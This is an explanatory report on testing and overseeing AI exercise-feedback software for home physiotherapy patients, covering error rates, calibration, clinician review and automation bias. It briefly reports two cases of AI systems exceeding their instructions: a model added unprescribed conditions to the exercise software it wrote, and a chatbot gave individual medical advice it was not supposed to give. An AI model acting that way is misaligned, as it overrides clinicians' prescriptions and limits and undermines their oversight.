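Suppose a system is tested on 100 form errors, of which 90 are slightly slow leg raises and 10 are moments when the example patient lets go of the worktop. If it finds 88 of the slow raises and only 2 of the dangerous moments, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity for the error that could make her fall is 20%.

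Developers should therefore set and report sensitivity separately for each type of error. Jánošová and colleagues worked with physiotherapists to define five errors per exercise and linked each to its own measurement, which makes this possible on a small scale. Zheng and colleagues' *FitAQA* covers more exercises with a common list of 38 errors, grouped into alignment, symmetry, stability, coordination, tempo and completeness. These groups describe the movement, so a physiotherapist would still have to rank the errors by danger. Standing up too fast, for example, may be trivial for a healthy adult but risky for someone who gets dizzy.

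How accurate a correction needs to be also depends on the harm it could do if it is wrong. Telling the example patient to hold the worktop when she is already holding it does her little harm, so a developer can accept many false alarms to catch nearly every real lapse. Telling her to bend her hip further is riskier, so the system should do so only when it has strong evidence.

Researchers also need many examples to show that sensitivity is high. If a system finds all 59 examples of an error, its true sensitivity is probably at least 95% (the lower 95% confidence limit). If it misses one, researchers need 93 examples in total to support the same claim. The calculation assumes independent examples, so 59 errors from three patients would not be enough. Researchers can't ask frail patients to lose their balance on purpose, so evidence about the most dangerous errors will probably be the hardest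 to collect.

### How the number of mistakes changes the result

Published figures show how much precision can fall when a patient makes fewer mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, software monitored 398 exercise instructions and recognised 88.6% of the completed ones and 87.5% of the failed ones.

Suppose a patient receives 100 instructions and fails 10. The software correctly reports about 9 failures (10 × 0.875). It also wrongly reports about 10 of the 90 completed instructions as failures (90 × 0.114). Only about 46% of the roughly 19 failures it reports are real. The table repeats the calculation for a patient who fails 30.

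| Instructions failed, out of 100 | Failures reported | Real failures among them | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 19 | 9 | 46% | 88% |
| 30 | 34 | 26 | 77% | 88% |

Overall accuracy stays at 88%, but for the first patient more than half of the reported failures are false. A developer who tests software on people who often make mistakes will therefore overestimate how reliable its corrections are for a patient with good form. In the study, therapists planned for 36.3% of the instructions to fail. At that rate, about 81% of the reported failures would be real.

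Kim and colleagues count a completed instruction as "positive", so they report the 88.6% as sensitivity and the 87.5% as specificity. Form errors in completed movements would probably be harder for software to detect than failures to complete an instruction.

For faults that are not dangerous, the software could wait to give feedback until it has detected the same fault in two consecutive repetitions. If its mistakes were independent from one repetition to the next, this would reduce false reports on acceptable movements from 11.4% to 1.3%, but it would also reduce detection of a fault present in both repetitions from 87.5% to 77%. In practice, false reports would fall by less, because a badly placed camera tends to cause the same mistake every time.

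### How far physiotherapists agree

Most tests use physiotherapists' judgments as the correct answers, but physiotherapists often disagree. Raw agreement exaggerates their consistency because two people who accept most movements will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In Biebl and colleagues' study, one physiotherapist accepted 71% of the segments and the other accepted 68%, so they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. They actually agreed on 83.3%, which gives a kappa of 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

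Agreement between physiotherapists depends on their experience. In *Agreement among physiotherapists in assessing patient performance of exercises for low-back pain*, Hermet, Roren and colleagues (2018) asked ten physiotherapists to watch videos of 42 patients and rate each performance from 0 to 10. The ICC was 0.48 overall, 0.66 among the six physiotherapists at a rehabilitation centre who mostly treated back pain, and only 0.28 among the four in primary care, partly because one of them scored very differently from the others. When the six from the centre rated the same videos a month later, each was fairly consistent with their earlier ratings (ICCs from 0.72 to 0.88). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from physiotherapists applying different standards.

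Therapists also agree less on how patients moved than on whether they completed a task. Ahmed and Rikakis (2026), in *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation*, recorded 105 stroke survivors doing a standard arm test. Two therapists gave different scores on 13.7% of 904 tasks, and their kappa was 0.75. For judgments of specific aspects of movement quality, which feedback on form requires, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.67.

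Agreement between raters varies similarly in research on other groups. The meta-analysis *The Development and Content of Movement Quality Assessments in Athletic Populations* found an average kappa of 0.63, with values from 0.20 for a single-leg squat to 0.89 for a type of push-up. In *Interexaminer Reliability and Validity of Quantity of Cervical Mobility*, 18 physiotherapy students inspected neck movements online. They largely agreed on the number of degrees (ICCs from 0.75 to 0.97), but kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.90 when they classified the same mobility, so better measurement would not settle disagreements about classification.

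The lowest figures come from *Usability, Acceptability, and Safety Analysis of a Computer-Tailored Web-Based Exercise Intervention* (Evans, Forbes and colleagues, 2021). Five exercise physiologists scored videos of 11 men with advanced prostate cancer doing exercises from a website, and the ICCs ranged from 0 to 0.592. Most scores were high, which may partly explain the low ICCs, since the ICC falls when the people being rated differ little. Even so, the study offers only weak support for its conclusion that the men did the exercises satisfactorily.

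These disagreements limit how well a test can measure an app's accuracy. If Biebl and colleagues' two physiotherapists were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have to be wrong on about 9% of segments for them to agree on 83.3%. A perfect app compared with either of them would then appear to be wrong on about 9% of segments. If both physiotherapists missed the same fault, an app that also missed it would score better than one that noticed it.

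Matching physiotherapists is also an easier standard to meet when they disagree more with each other. An app could be quite inconsistent and still equal the level of agreement within Hermet and colleagues' primary-care group. Requiring software to match at least one of two experts is also lenient. Ahmed and Rikakis's system did so on every task where the therapists disagreed, but so did a simpler method, which matched the same therapist 98% of the time.

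Narrower questions can improve agreement. When experts rechecked a sample of the *FitAQA* questions about visible details, such as whether the heels were on the floor, they gave the same answer 98.4% of the time, although the team had already removed unclear cases. Better labels can also improve the software. Ahmed and Rikakis trained the same model first on ordinary scores from single clinicians and then on more detailed annotations, and its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.4%. Some faults can be measured directly. A pair of force plates could measure how much weight the example patient puts on each leg, and the physiotherapist would then decide how much imbalance matters.

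### Calibration and when to give no verdict

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Vision-language models are often overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested three model families on questions about medical images and found that neither larger models nor prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning solved the problem. Byun recommends adjusting the model's confidence scores afterwards. A developer compares the model's confidence with its results on separate test cases. If the model is right only 65% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the software converts 90% to 65%.

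Calibration alone doesn't identify the wrong verdicts. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical image models, whose confidence scores clustered around their average accuracy whether the answer was right or wrong.

Useful confidence scores allow a system to abstain, which means giving no verdict when it is unsure. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines two measures of the trade-off:

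coverage = verdicts given ÷ all cases

risk = wrong verdicts given ÷ verdicts given

Suppose a system judges all of the example patient's 100 sit-to-stands and gets 15 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 15%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, it might judge 60 and get 3 wrong. Coverage falls to 60% and risk to 5%. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses separate test cases to choose the confidence threshold. The acceptable risk should be lower for verdicts about dangerous errors.

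When a system doesn't judge a movement, it has to tell the patient, because she may take silence as approval. "I couldn't see your right hip" is more useful than a low confidence score, because she can respond by moving the tablet. Developers should also report coverage (the share of movements the system judges) for each patient, because an average can hide the few people whose movements it rarely judges.

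A system's confidence should fall when it has less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns that confidence gives false security if it stays high when the model receives fewer frames. A simple check is to remove frames or cover the patient's hip and see whether confidence drops. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), the confidence of five language models often stayed high when clinical information was missing. A home exercise system could also be overconfident if it has no record of a patient's surgery.

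Low uncertainty can be a sign of overconfidence. Ahmed and Rikakis report that their system reduced average uncertainty by 96%, to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that figure were well calibrated, the system would be wrong at most about 2% of the time. Its task scores differed from the clinicians' consensus 5.8% of the time, so the system, though accurate, was probably overconfident.

Good average calibration can also hide problems in smaller groups. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can be harmful for less common conditions even when average calibration looks good. Exercise software may have a similar weakness with patients who move badly. In *PhaseAware*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained software to score squats and found its errors varied more for poor and middling movements than for good ones. A threshold chosen mainly on good movements could therefore let through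 too many wrong verdicts about the patients who most need correction.

### A sound test

A test should start with patients who have the condition the system is meant for. For the example patient, that means people in the first weeks after hip fracture surgery, including some who use walking frames. The number of people matters more than the number of images. Lorenz and colleagues analysed 127,828 images, but these came from only four healthy adults. If the developer trained the system on patients, none of them should appear in the test, because the system may have learned how those individuals move. Ahmed and Rikakis did not split any patient's recordings between the training and test sets for this reason.

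The patients should then exercise at home, with their own lighting, clothes and furniture, and set up the tablet themselves. Laboratory simulations help identify which conditions to check. In Lorenz and colleagues' test, blur and dim light changed MediaPipe's average error by only about 0.1°, but moving a single camera from the front to the side raised it by 2.2°, or 37%. At first, the software can record its feedback without showing it to patients, so that mistakes don't affect them.

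Physiotherapists should judge the same movements as the software without seeing its verdicts, as they did in Biebl and colleagues' study. The four outside clinicians who reviewed Ahmed and Rikakis's system checked scores it had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. At least two physiotherapists should rate each movement, using written criteria and extra camera angles, and the results should include cases where they disagree. A language model can help screen written advice, but it should not be the only grader. Li, Lin and colleagues advise giving clinicians' safety ratings more weight than a model's.

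If the developer claims that the system works for any exercise, the test should use exercises that the developer did not use in training or prompt tuning. New recordings of an exercise used in development are an easier test. Zheng, Liu and colleagues evaluated their method on two datasets, where it explained 84% and 72% of the variation in scores. Both datasets contained squats, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work on leg raises.

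Researchers should report missed errors, false corrections and coverage separately by impairment, age, skin tone and body size, with enough people in each group to reveal a difference. Biebl and colleagues found no clear difference by age, sex or body mass index (BMI), but only four participants were men and only four had a BMI above 30. The app agreed with the first physiotherapist on 74% of segments in the higher-BMI group and 83% for the other participants, but the sample was too small to tell whether this gap was real. Biebl and colleagues did not report results by skin tone. The physiotherapists' ratings may also be biased. In *Assessing inter- and intra-rater reliability of movement scores*, Ross, Zhao and colleagues (2024) turned recordings of 542 athletes into animated figures to study how body shape affects experts' scoring.

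The system should judge every recording several times, because a language model's verdict can change from one run to the next. *FitAQA* reports the average of three runs, which gives a steadier score but doesn't show how often individual verdicts change. If a model were right 80% of the time and its mistakes were independent between runs, two runs would disagree on 32% of movements. A patient could hear "good" and "bend further" for identical sit-to-stands. The test should also vary the wording of the instructions, because Monte e Freitas and colleagues found that wording alone could change a verdict.

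The developer should repeat the test after every update to the language model, the prompt or the pose estimation software. The test recordings must be private, because a new model may have been trained on public videos. The comparison should list the dangerous errors that the old version caught and the new one misses, even if overall accuracy has improved. The developer should also reset the confidence threshold, because 80% confidence may correspond to a different accuracy in the new model.

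## How clinicians can oversee the feedback

A physiotherapist can oversee automated feedback by writing the prescription beforehand, approving messages before they go out, watching sessions live, reviewing them afterwards, or looking only at cases the software flags. Each method catches different errors, and the most thorough ones take the most time. Checks can also fail, because clinicians sometimes accept an incorrect automated verdict even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

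### Writing the prescription beforehand

If a physiotherapist chooses the exercises, doses and precautions, a language model can't choose unsuitable ones, which prevents some of the most serious errors before the patient starts. Kim and colleagues tested this design with software generated from therapists' exercises.

Each of the 20 therapists held a video session with the standardised patient, who played someone with a weak right arm and wore a brace that limited her elbow. Each therapist then wrote two arm exercises, one adapted from a worksheet and one from scratch. Grok 3.0 Beta, which the researchers had picked from four models in April 2025, converted the 40 exercises into software for a headset, which read out the instructions and tracked her movements.

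The software delivered 397 of the 398 instructions correctly, and the one error was a harmless repetition. It was less accurate at judging whether the patient had completed an instruction, and was right 352 times (88.4%). The therapists had decided in advance which instructions she would leave incomplete, so software that always reported success would have been right only about 64% of the time.

For ten instructions, the model added a condition that the therapist had not prescribed, and the software checked for it. Most of the other wrong verdicts came from vision software misreading the patient's movements. A therapist could easily overlook an added condition, because it is in the software's code and the instructions on the screen are correct. Each exercise programme had about ten instructions, so as many as one in four programmes may have contained such a condition. Kim and colleagues did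 not include a manual check of the code before the patient used the software. A developer could have the software list its checks in plain words, such as "continue when the elbow is straight", for the therapist to approve.

Monitoring errors also disrupt the pace of the exercises. The software waits after each instruction until it detects the movement or a time limit runs out. If the example patient lifts her leg to the side and holds it there as instructed, but a chair hides her foot, the software may not detect the lift, leaving her standing on one leg while it waits. The next instruction may also come before her foot is back on the floor. Therapists judged the pace unsuitable for 29 of the 398 instructions. A therapist could set a maximum holding time to limit the long waits, but this would not stop the software from moving on too early.

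Eighteen of the 20 therapists judged the software no riskier than a paper worksheet, and the other two disagreed mainly because of the pacing. These opinions are weak evidence of how often patients would be injured at home, because they concern one actor with a therapist watching.

All 20 therapists found the software easy to create, and 15 said they would adopt it. Those who hesitated mostly objected to the monitoring. One did not know how far to trust it at home, "when I can't look at it". Others wanted more detail than "complete" or "incomplete", such as which part of a multi-part instruction the patient had failed.

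The design's main advantage is flexibility. Kim and colleagues estimated that a conventional app with a fixed exercise library could have delivered only 22 of the 40 programmes. In the others, therapists had changed the procedure, added household objects or written rules such as moving the arm sideways if an object was too heavy to lift. The example patient's physiotherapist could likewise allow her to push on the chair arms for now. The estimate is rough because the researchers built the "conventional app" themselves from worksheets and published trials. It also shows only that the model could produce working software for every programme, not that the software monitored patients reliably, and the monitoring still made mistakes.

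Writing the prescription takes little extra time if the physiotherapist would have written a home exercise programme anyway, and many of the therapists thought the software would save them effort. But a prescription can't detect when the software misses an error or gives a false correction during the exercise, and it goes out of date as the patient recovers.

### Approving messages before the patient sees them

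Physiotherapists can approve changes to a programme and answers to patients' questions before they are sent. Approval is too slow for cues during exercise, because a patient needs a correction to a sit-to-stand while doing it, and a physiotherapist may not review it until the next morning. A physiotherapist can approve a set of cues in advance, but the software still has to choose the right one.

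In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested having doctors approve a chatbot's work in medical consultations, with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The chatbot, Google's g-AMIE, asked about symptoms and medical history but was not supposed to give individual advice. It then drafted a medical note and a message with a diagnosis and next steps. An experienced doctor could edit both and then send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

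The doctors spent about 40% less time overseeing g-AMIE than doctors in an earlier study had spent on full text consultations. They sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. However, independent doctors judged the final decision appropriate in only half of the scenarios, and the usual problem was inadequate editing. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. This may be partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, which left more room to make them worse than to improve them.

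Clinicians who only approve the final message also don't supervise the conversation before it. g-AMIE gave individual advice in 10% of consultations, even though a second AI component screened every reply. It asked about only 64% of the red flags that examiners considered important, although the clinicians in the comparison groups did worse. If nobody asks the example patient about her calf, her physiotherapist may approve a sensible message about stiffness without knowing that the calf is swollen.

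Research in ordinary clinical work suggests that AI drafts save clinicians a modest amount of time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which implies that clinicians still spent roughly four and a half minutes on each reply. In the real-world pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they sent and did not consistently save time. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), unnecessary detail adds to the editing, as do errors.

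Clinicians need time to check even good AI drafts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI reports on 24 cases. They changed about 8% of the content on average and rated the drafts nearly as good as their own work. Reviews still took as long as before, because the physicians were responsible for the reports and had to verify everything.

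### Watching live or reviewing afterwards

Physiotherapists catch the widest range of errors by watching exercise sessions live. On a video call, they can notice a fault that the software missed, cancel a false correction within seconds and ask a patient why she is leaning. But they can't steady a patient who loses her balance, and they have the same camera view as the software.

Live observation would also take 50 hours a year for a patient who does 150 sessions of 20 minutes each. A physiotherapist could watch several patients at once, but she would then probably rely on the software to direct her attention. It may make more sense to watch the first session and the first attempt at any new exercise, when a badly placed camera or a misunderstood instruction is most likely to show up.

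Reviewing recordings afterwards is more flexible. A physiotherapist can find faults that recur across sessions, notice that the patient's range of movement is shrinking, and change a programme that no longer suits her. But with weekly reviews and three sessions a week, the example patient could repeat a fault, or follow a false correction, for three sessions before anyone noticed.

The time needed for oversight depends on how much the physiotherapist watches. In Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, therapists took an average of 49 seconds to judge one aspect of a stroke survivor's movement with the help of AI scores and measurements. At that rate, reviewing each of the example patient's 100 sit-to-stands for a single fault would take 82 minutes, far longer than the patient would take to do them.

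### Reviewing only flagged cases

Software can save time by selecting the repetitions that a physiotherapist should see. The figures in the table are for the hypothetical system described earlier, which found 15 of 20 form errors and wrongly reported 16 of 80 acceptable movements as errors. They are based on an assumed review time of 49 seconds per clip.

| Clips reviewed | Number | Time | False corrections included | Missed errors included |
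|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All repetitions | 100 | 82 min | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| Reported errors only | 31 | 25 min | 16 of 16 | 0 of 5 |
| Reported errors and 10 random others | 41 | 33 min | 16 of 16 | 0.7 of 5 on average |

If the physiotherapist sees only reported errors, she can find every false correction but none of the missed errors. If she also reviews ten random clips, she has about a 55% chance of seeing at least one missed error in that session and about a 91% chance over three similar sessions, though she still has to recognise the error.

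Software can also direct a reviewer's attention to part of a movement. PhaseAware, the squat-scoring program from Zheng and colleagues, divides each squat into three equal periods, labelled descent, bottom and ascent, and the body into trunk, arms and legs. It hides one period or body part at a time and recalculates the score. If hiding the ascent changes the score most, the program flags it for the reviewer.

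These suggestions show what influenced the score, so they won't help the reviewer find a fault that the program ignored. The equal periods may also not match how a patient moves. If the example patient lowers herself quickly and struggles to rise, much of her ascent will carry the label "bottom". Zheng and colleagues reasonably describe the suggestions as a guide to where to look, but they tested the program on existing recordings and did not measure whether it helped reviewers find errors.

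A missing flag may also influence the reviewer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions worse. When the researchers withheld those predictions, the rate of unnecessary treatment returned to normal, but the clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI. This undertreatment occurred among clinicians who were new to AI but not among those experienced with it. A physiotherapist who is used to seeing flags might similarly take an unflagged session as a sign that nothing is wrong.

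The benefit of an immediate flag depends on how soon somebody reads it. If nobody reads a flag about a loss of balance until Monday, it is no better than a weekly review. Deciding which events should interrupt a physiotherapist at once is a separate question of escalation.

### How commercial services describe their arrangements

According to Hill, in *At-home physiotherapy*, an article on Sword Health's website, a physiotherapist at the company writes the exercise plan, the AI corrects the patient's form during exercise, and the physiotherapist reviews progress after every session. The physiotherapist shares a conversation thread with the patient and the AI, and steps in when a decision needs a human.

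These are the company's claims. Hill does not say how long a review takes or whether the physiotherapist watches the video, reads a summary or checks the AI's corrections. A physiotherapist who sees only "12 repetitions completed, two corrections" has reviewed the session in some sense, but could not tell if both corrections were wrong.

Hinge Health, a competitor, puts more emphasis on automation. When it announced its proposed stock market listing, the company said it uses software "to largely automate care" for joint and muscle problems. It also estimated from 2024 data that its platform cut the human care-team hours associated with traditional physical therapy by about 95%, which would reduce an hour of staff time to three minutes.

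Hinge Health still employs doctors, physical therapists, nurses and health coaches. It says that its movement measurements help clinicians make treatment decisions, and that the first task of its AI assistant, Robin, is to recognise flare-ups of pain. The estimated 95% saving in staff time leaves three minutes for each hour of traditional care, but it does not measure how many errors the remaining staff find. If those three minutes also have to cover messages, plan changes and calls, reviewers can watch very few video clips.

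### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People may accept a wrong verdict, or overlook a problem because the system did not report it. According to the report, the causes include mental shortcuts and a belief that the system's judgment is better than one's own.

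Lee and Chew's experiment is the most relevant to exercise feedback. Seven therapists, averaging about 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged the range of motion or looked for compensatory movements, such as leaning the trunk. They gave their own verdict, saw the AI's score and a chart of the three measurements that most influenced it, and then gave a final verdict. Each therapist judged eight cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was wrong in five of the eight.

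When the AI was wrong, the therapists' F1 fell by 8.6 points after they saw its output. They had the video and the measurements and had already given their own answer, but some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. Among ten people with no rehabilitation experience, F1 fell by 18 points. This suggests that patients may be even less able than therapists to reject a false correction.

The therapists also judged eight cases with an added explanation of how the measurements would have to change for the AI to reach a different verdict. With this explanation, F1 fell by only 2.8 points when the AI was wrong. Across all 56 judgments, therapists accepted 11 fewer wrong verdicts but rejected six more correct ones, for a net gain of five right answers. Each judgment took 70 seconds instead of 49. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven therapists and an unusually high share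 of wrong verdicts. Therapists may also trust a system more if it is usually right, and so follow its rare errors more readily.

Experiments in other fields have also found automation bias, though its size varies greatly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI to judge whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. They abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a mistake thanks to the AI in only 29. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

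*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much stronger effect among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The researchers built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were simulated, so these numbers don't predict how radiologists would respond to a real product.

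Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. Part of the gap may exist because the correct advice helped the second group.

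#### Errors in drafts and summaries

There is less evidence on how often clinicians miss errors in AI-written text, and the studies are small. In a pilot of 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of summaries written by doctors. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. A low editing rate can therefore mean that reviewers missed errors, so a company shouldn't present it as proof of quality.

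In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one with invented content, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the invented content, and the least experienced doctor left it in. One draft is far too few to estimate how often reviewers miss invented content, but it shows that a single reviewer can miss it.

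Omissions are harder to notice than invented details because nothing on the page is wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) explains that to catch them, a busy clinician would have to apply a separate checklist as well as answer the patient's message. The researchers built a second AI check for the drafts, which found more errors with fewer false alarms when it could draw on local context. A fixed checklist beside the draft would be a simpler safeguard.

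AHRQ, a US government health research agency, describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output. Reviewing can be harder than it looks, because the clinician starts from a fluent answer and has to find reasons to doubt it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs the video clip, the measurement and the advice together to find out whether a description was wrong. Suppose the tablet tells the example patient to lift her right leg higher. From the advice alone, the physiotherapist can judge only whether it is sensible for someone after hip surgery. The software's measurement, a lift of 18° against a target of 25°, seems to support the advice, but the physiotherapist needs the video to check that measurement.

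The clip shows that the patient had turned 45° away from the camera. From that angle, a true 25° lift looks like 18° in a flat picture, so she had met the target and the correction was false. The clip alone might not have been enough, because physiotherapists can't judge small angles reliably by eye. With all three side by side, the reviewer can see that the measurement was wrong and why.

The video clip should continue into the next repetition, so the reviewer can see how the patient responded to the feedback. If she was wrongly told to lift her leg higher and tilted her trunk to do it, the feedback caused an error in her form. The screen should also show the prescription, because software that measures a movement correctly can still give bad advice if its target is wrong. For a vision-language model that makes no measurements, the reviewer needs both the frames the model received and the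 full clip, since the model may have missed an error that happened between frames.

Vedadi and colleagues built a similar screen after interviewing ten doctors. It shows the full conversation beside the medical note and the draft message, so the doctor can check the note against what the patient said. The physicians who reviewed reports on chronic disease found it easy to locate information when a chart appeared next to the text it supported, but this didn't shorten the review.

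Measurements can also help therapists agree. In *A human-AI collaborative approach for clinical decision making on rehabilitation assessment*, therapists' agreement on exercise assessments was 0.71 when they saw an analysis of the patient's movement and 0.66 when they didn't. But in Lee and Chew's experiment, therapists who saw the chart agreed slightly more with one another even when the AI was wrong, apparently because the AI led them towards the same mistake.

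The layout should therefore make physiotherapists think before they see the software's verdict, for example by showing the clip and recording their judgment first. The therapists in Lee and Chew's study worked in this order and still deferred too often, so the software should also keep both judgments and send serious disagreements to a colleague. Ahmed and Rikakis recommend pairing each explanation with an honest statement of confidence, and warn that a poorly matched explanation can increase over-reliance. It may be more useful to tell physiotherapists about the software's known weaknesses, such as missing half of all sideways shifts.

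A service can also measure how well its physiotherapists review by occasionally inserting recordings with known errors into the queue. It can then see how many they catch, and whether they catch fewer late in the day or when the queue is long.

### The case for lighter oversight

The argument for lighter oversight starts from the shortage of physiotherapy. Hill writes that patients in Portugal's public health system can wait months for specialist physiotherapy. If software lets each physiotherapist treat more people, some patients will get help sooner, and care may cost less. Most home exercise is unsupervised today, and the example patient would otherwise have only a sheet of paper, so even a brief weekly review could find problems that nobody would see now. Requiring a physiotherapist to check every repetition would make the service so expensive that few patients could use it.

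This is a strong argument against constant supervision, but it doesn't justify a token review. Software can praise a harmful movement, correct a good one or raise the dose by mistake, which a printed exercise sheet can't do. With very little oversight, it could therefore be worse than paper for some patients, even if it is better on average. People on a waiting list pose a particular difficulty because no physiotherapist has examined them and written a prescription for the software to follow.

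The expected time savings may also conflict with the purpose of the review. The physicians who verified every part of the chronic disease reports saved no time. The junior doctors at NYU Langone edited AI summaries less and left more errors in them. Vedadi and colleagues found a substantial time saving, but many of the edits were inadequate. A service that promises both careful review and very few staff hours should have to show how many errors its reviewers find.

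A reasonable compromise is to concentrate clinicians' time where an error is most likely or most dangerous. The example patient's physiotherapist could write the programme, set limits the software can't change, and watch the first session live. For the next few weeks, she could review six clips from each session, chosen partly from the reported errors and partly at random. At 49 seconds each, that takes about five minutes per session, or 15 minutes a week. She could then review fewer clips if the software's verdicts proved accurate, and more again after a new exercise or a software update. No trial has tested this schedule, but it would take far less of her time than live supervision and could help her find errors the software doesn't report.

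## When a human should step in

A weekly review comes too late for a patient who has a blood clot or a fall, so software that gives exercise feedback needs rules for escalation, or passing a patient or a decision to a human. For known warning signs, fixed rules are a safer trigger than a language model's judgement, because models still miss some urgent symptoms. Neither rules nor models can act on symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, so the software also has to ask about them.

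### Before the first session

Some patients should see a clinician before starting home physiotherapy. *A Physical Therapy Clinical Framework for Temporomandibular Disorders* is about jaw problems, but its first step applies more widely. Before choosing a treatment, the physiotherapist checks whether physiotherapy is safe for the patient. The framework recommends referral if the physiotherapist suspects an infection, cancer, neurological disease or a recent injury, and it recommends repeating the check whenever new information emerges. Someone with undiagnosed symptoms, such as back pain with unexplained weight loss, should not start with an app. An app that screens patients only on the first day would miss a symptom that begins in the third week.

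When a patient has recently had surgery, the software needs the surgical team's restrictions. Hu and colleagues point out that precautions after a hip fracture depend on the type of fracture, the operation, the stability of the repair and how much weight the leg may take. Many patients could not supply these details themselves.

*Evaluating the Performance of Balance Physiotherapy Exercises Using a Sensory Platform* (Tsakanikas, Gatsios and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 guideline from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. The guideline recommended an early, detailed individual assessment for older people at risk of falling. NICE replaced it in 2025 but still recommends such an assessment for people at high risk, including a check for cognitive impairment. A patient with memory problems may forget a precaution between sets and may need a carer present.

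The American College of Sports Medicine's guidelines list heart problems that a doctor should treat before the patient exercises, including unstable angina (chest pain that is new, worsening or present at rest), uncontrolled heart rhythm problems and uncontrolled heart failure.

People who meet these criteria need an assessment first, but they don't have to be excluded permanently. Evans and colleagues required each man with advanced prostate cancer to get his doctor's consent before trying their exercise website. The website chose exercises that avoided heavy loads on bones containing tumours. An exercise physiologist checked each programme before the man began and did not need to remove any exercises.

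The example patient has had recent surgery and probably broke her hip in a fall, so she meets at least two of the criteria. Her physiotherapist should therefore assess her in person before she uses the tablet alone.

### Warning signs and pain rules

Hu and colleagues list the complications that patients need to recognise after hip fracture surgery: blood clots in the leg or lung, infection, delirium, pressure injuries and an unexpected loss of function. A camera might detect the loss of function, for example if a patient who managed ten sit-to-stands on Monday manages only three on Wednesday. The software depends on the patient to report most of the others.

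Whether a patient reports a warning sign can depend on how the app words its questions. In cauda equina syndrome, for example, something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. According to *Cauda Equina Syndrome*, a survey of primary care in England, its clinical features are back or leg pain together with bladder, bowel or sexual problems, or altered feeling in the area that would touch a saddle. *Physiotherapist's Management of Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome in the United Kingdom* describes it as an emergency that requires surgery within 48 hours of the first symptoms. *Dural Sac Cross-Sectional Area Measurement as an Indicator of Cauda Equina Syndrome* reports that clinicians often regard painless difficulty in passing urine as the most specific warning sign. A patient might not mention this if the app asks only whether she has lost control of her bladder, so the app should ask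 about both.

The patient and physiotherapist should agree on a pain limit. In Evans and colleagues' study, the supervisor stopped an exercise if pain rose above 3 out of 10. Two of the 11 men reported pain of 3 to 4, which came from old knee injuries and went away when they stopped moving. Under the knee replacement protocol described earlier, the physiotherapist reconsiders the treatment at a score of 5. A single limit for everyone would work badly, because a patient whose usual pain is 4 could not complete a session under a limit of 3. Her physiotherapist could instead tell her to stop if her pain rises two points above its usual level or reaches an upper limit set regardless of that level.

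Pain that lasts into the next day may mean that the exercise dose was too high. The software can detect this only if it prompts patients to report on the previous session before they start a new one.

### Three levels of escalation

Cancer services already sort symptoms by urgency. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* uses a British system that classifies patients' symptoms as red (urgent), amber (review within 24 hours) or green (self-care). The table suggests a similar system for home exercise, which each clinic would need to adapt.

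| Level | Triggers | Who receives the alert | If nobody answers |
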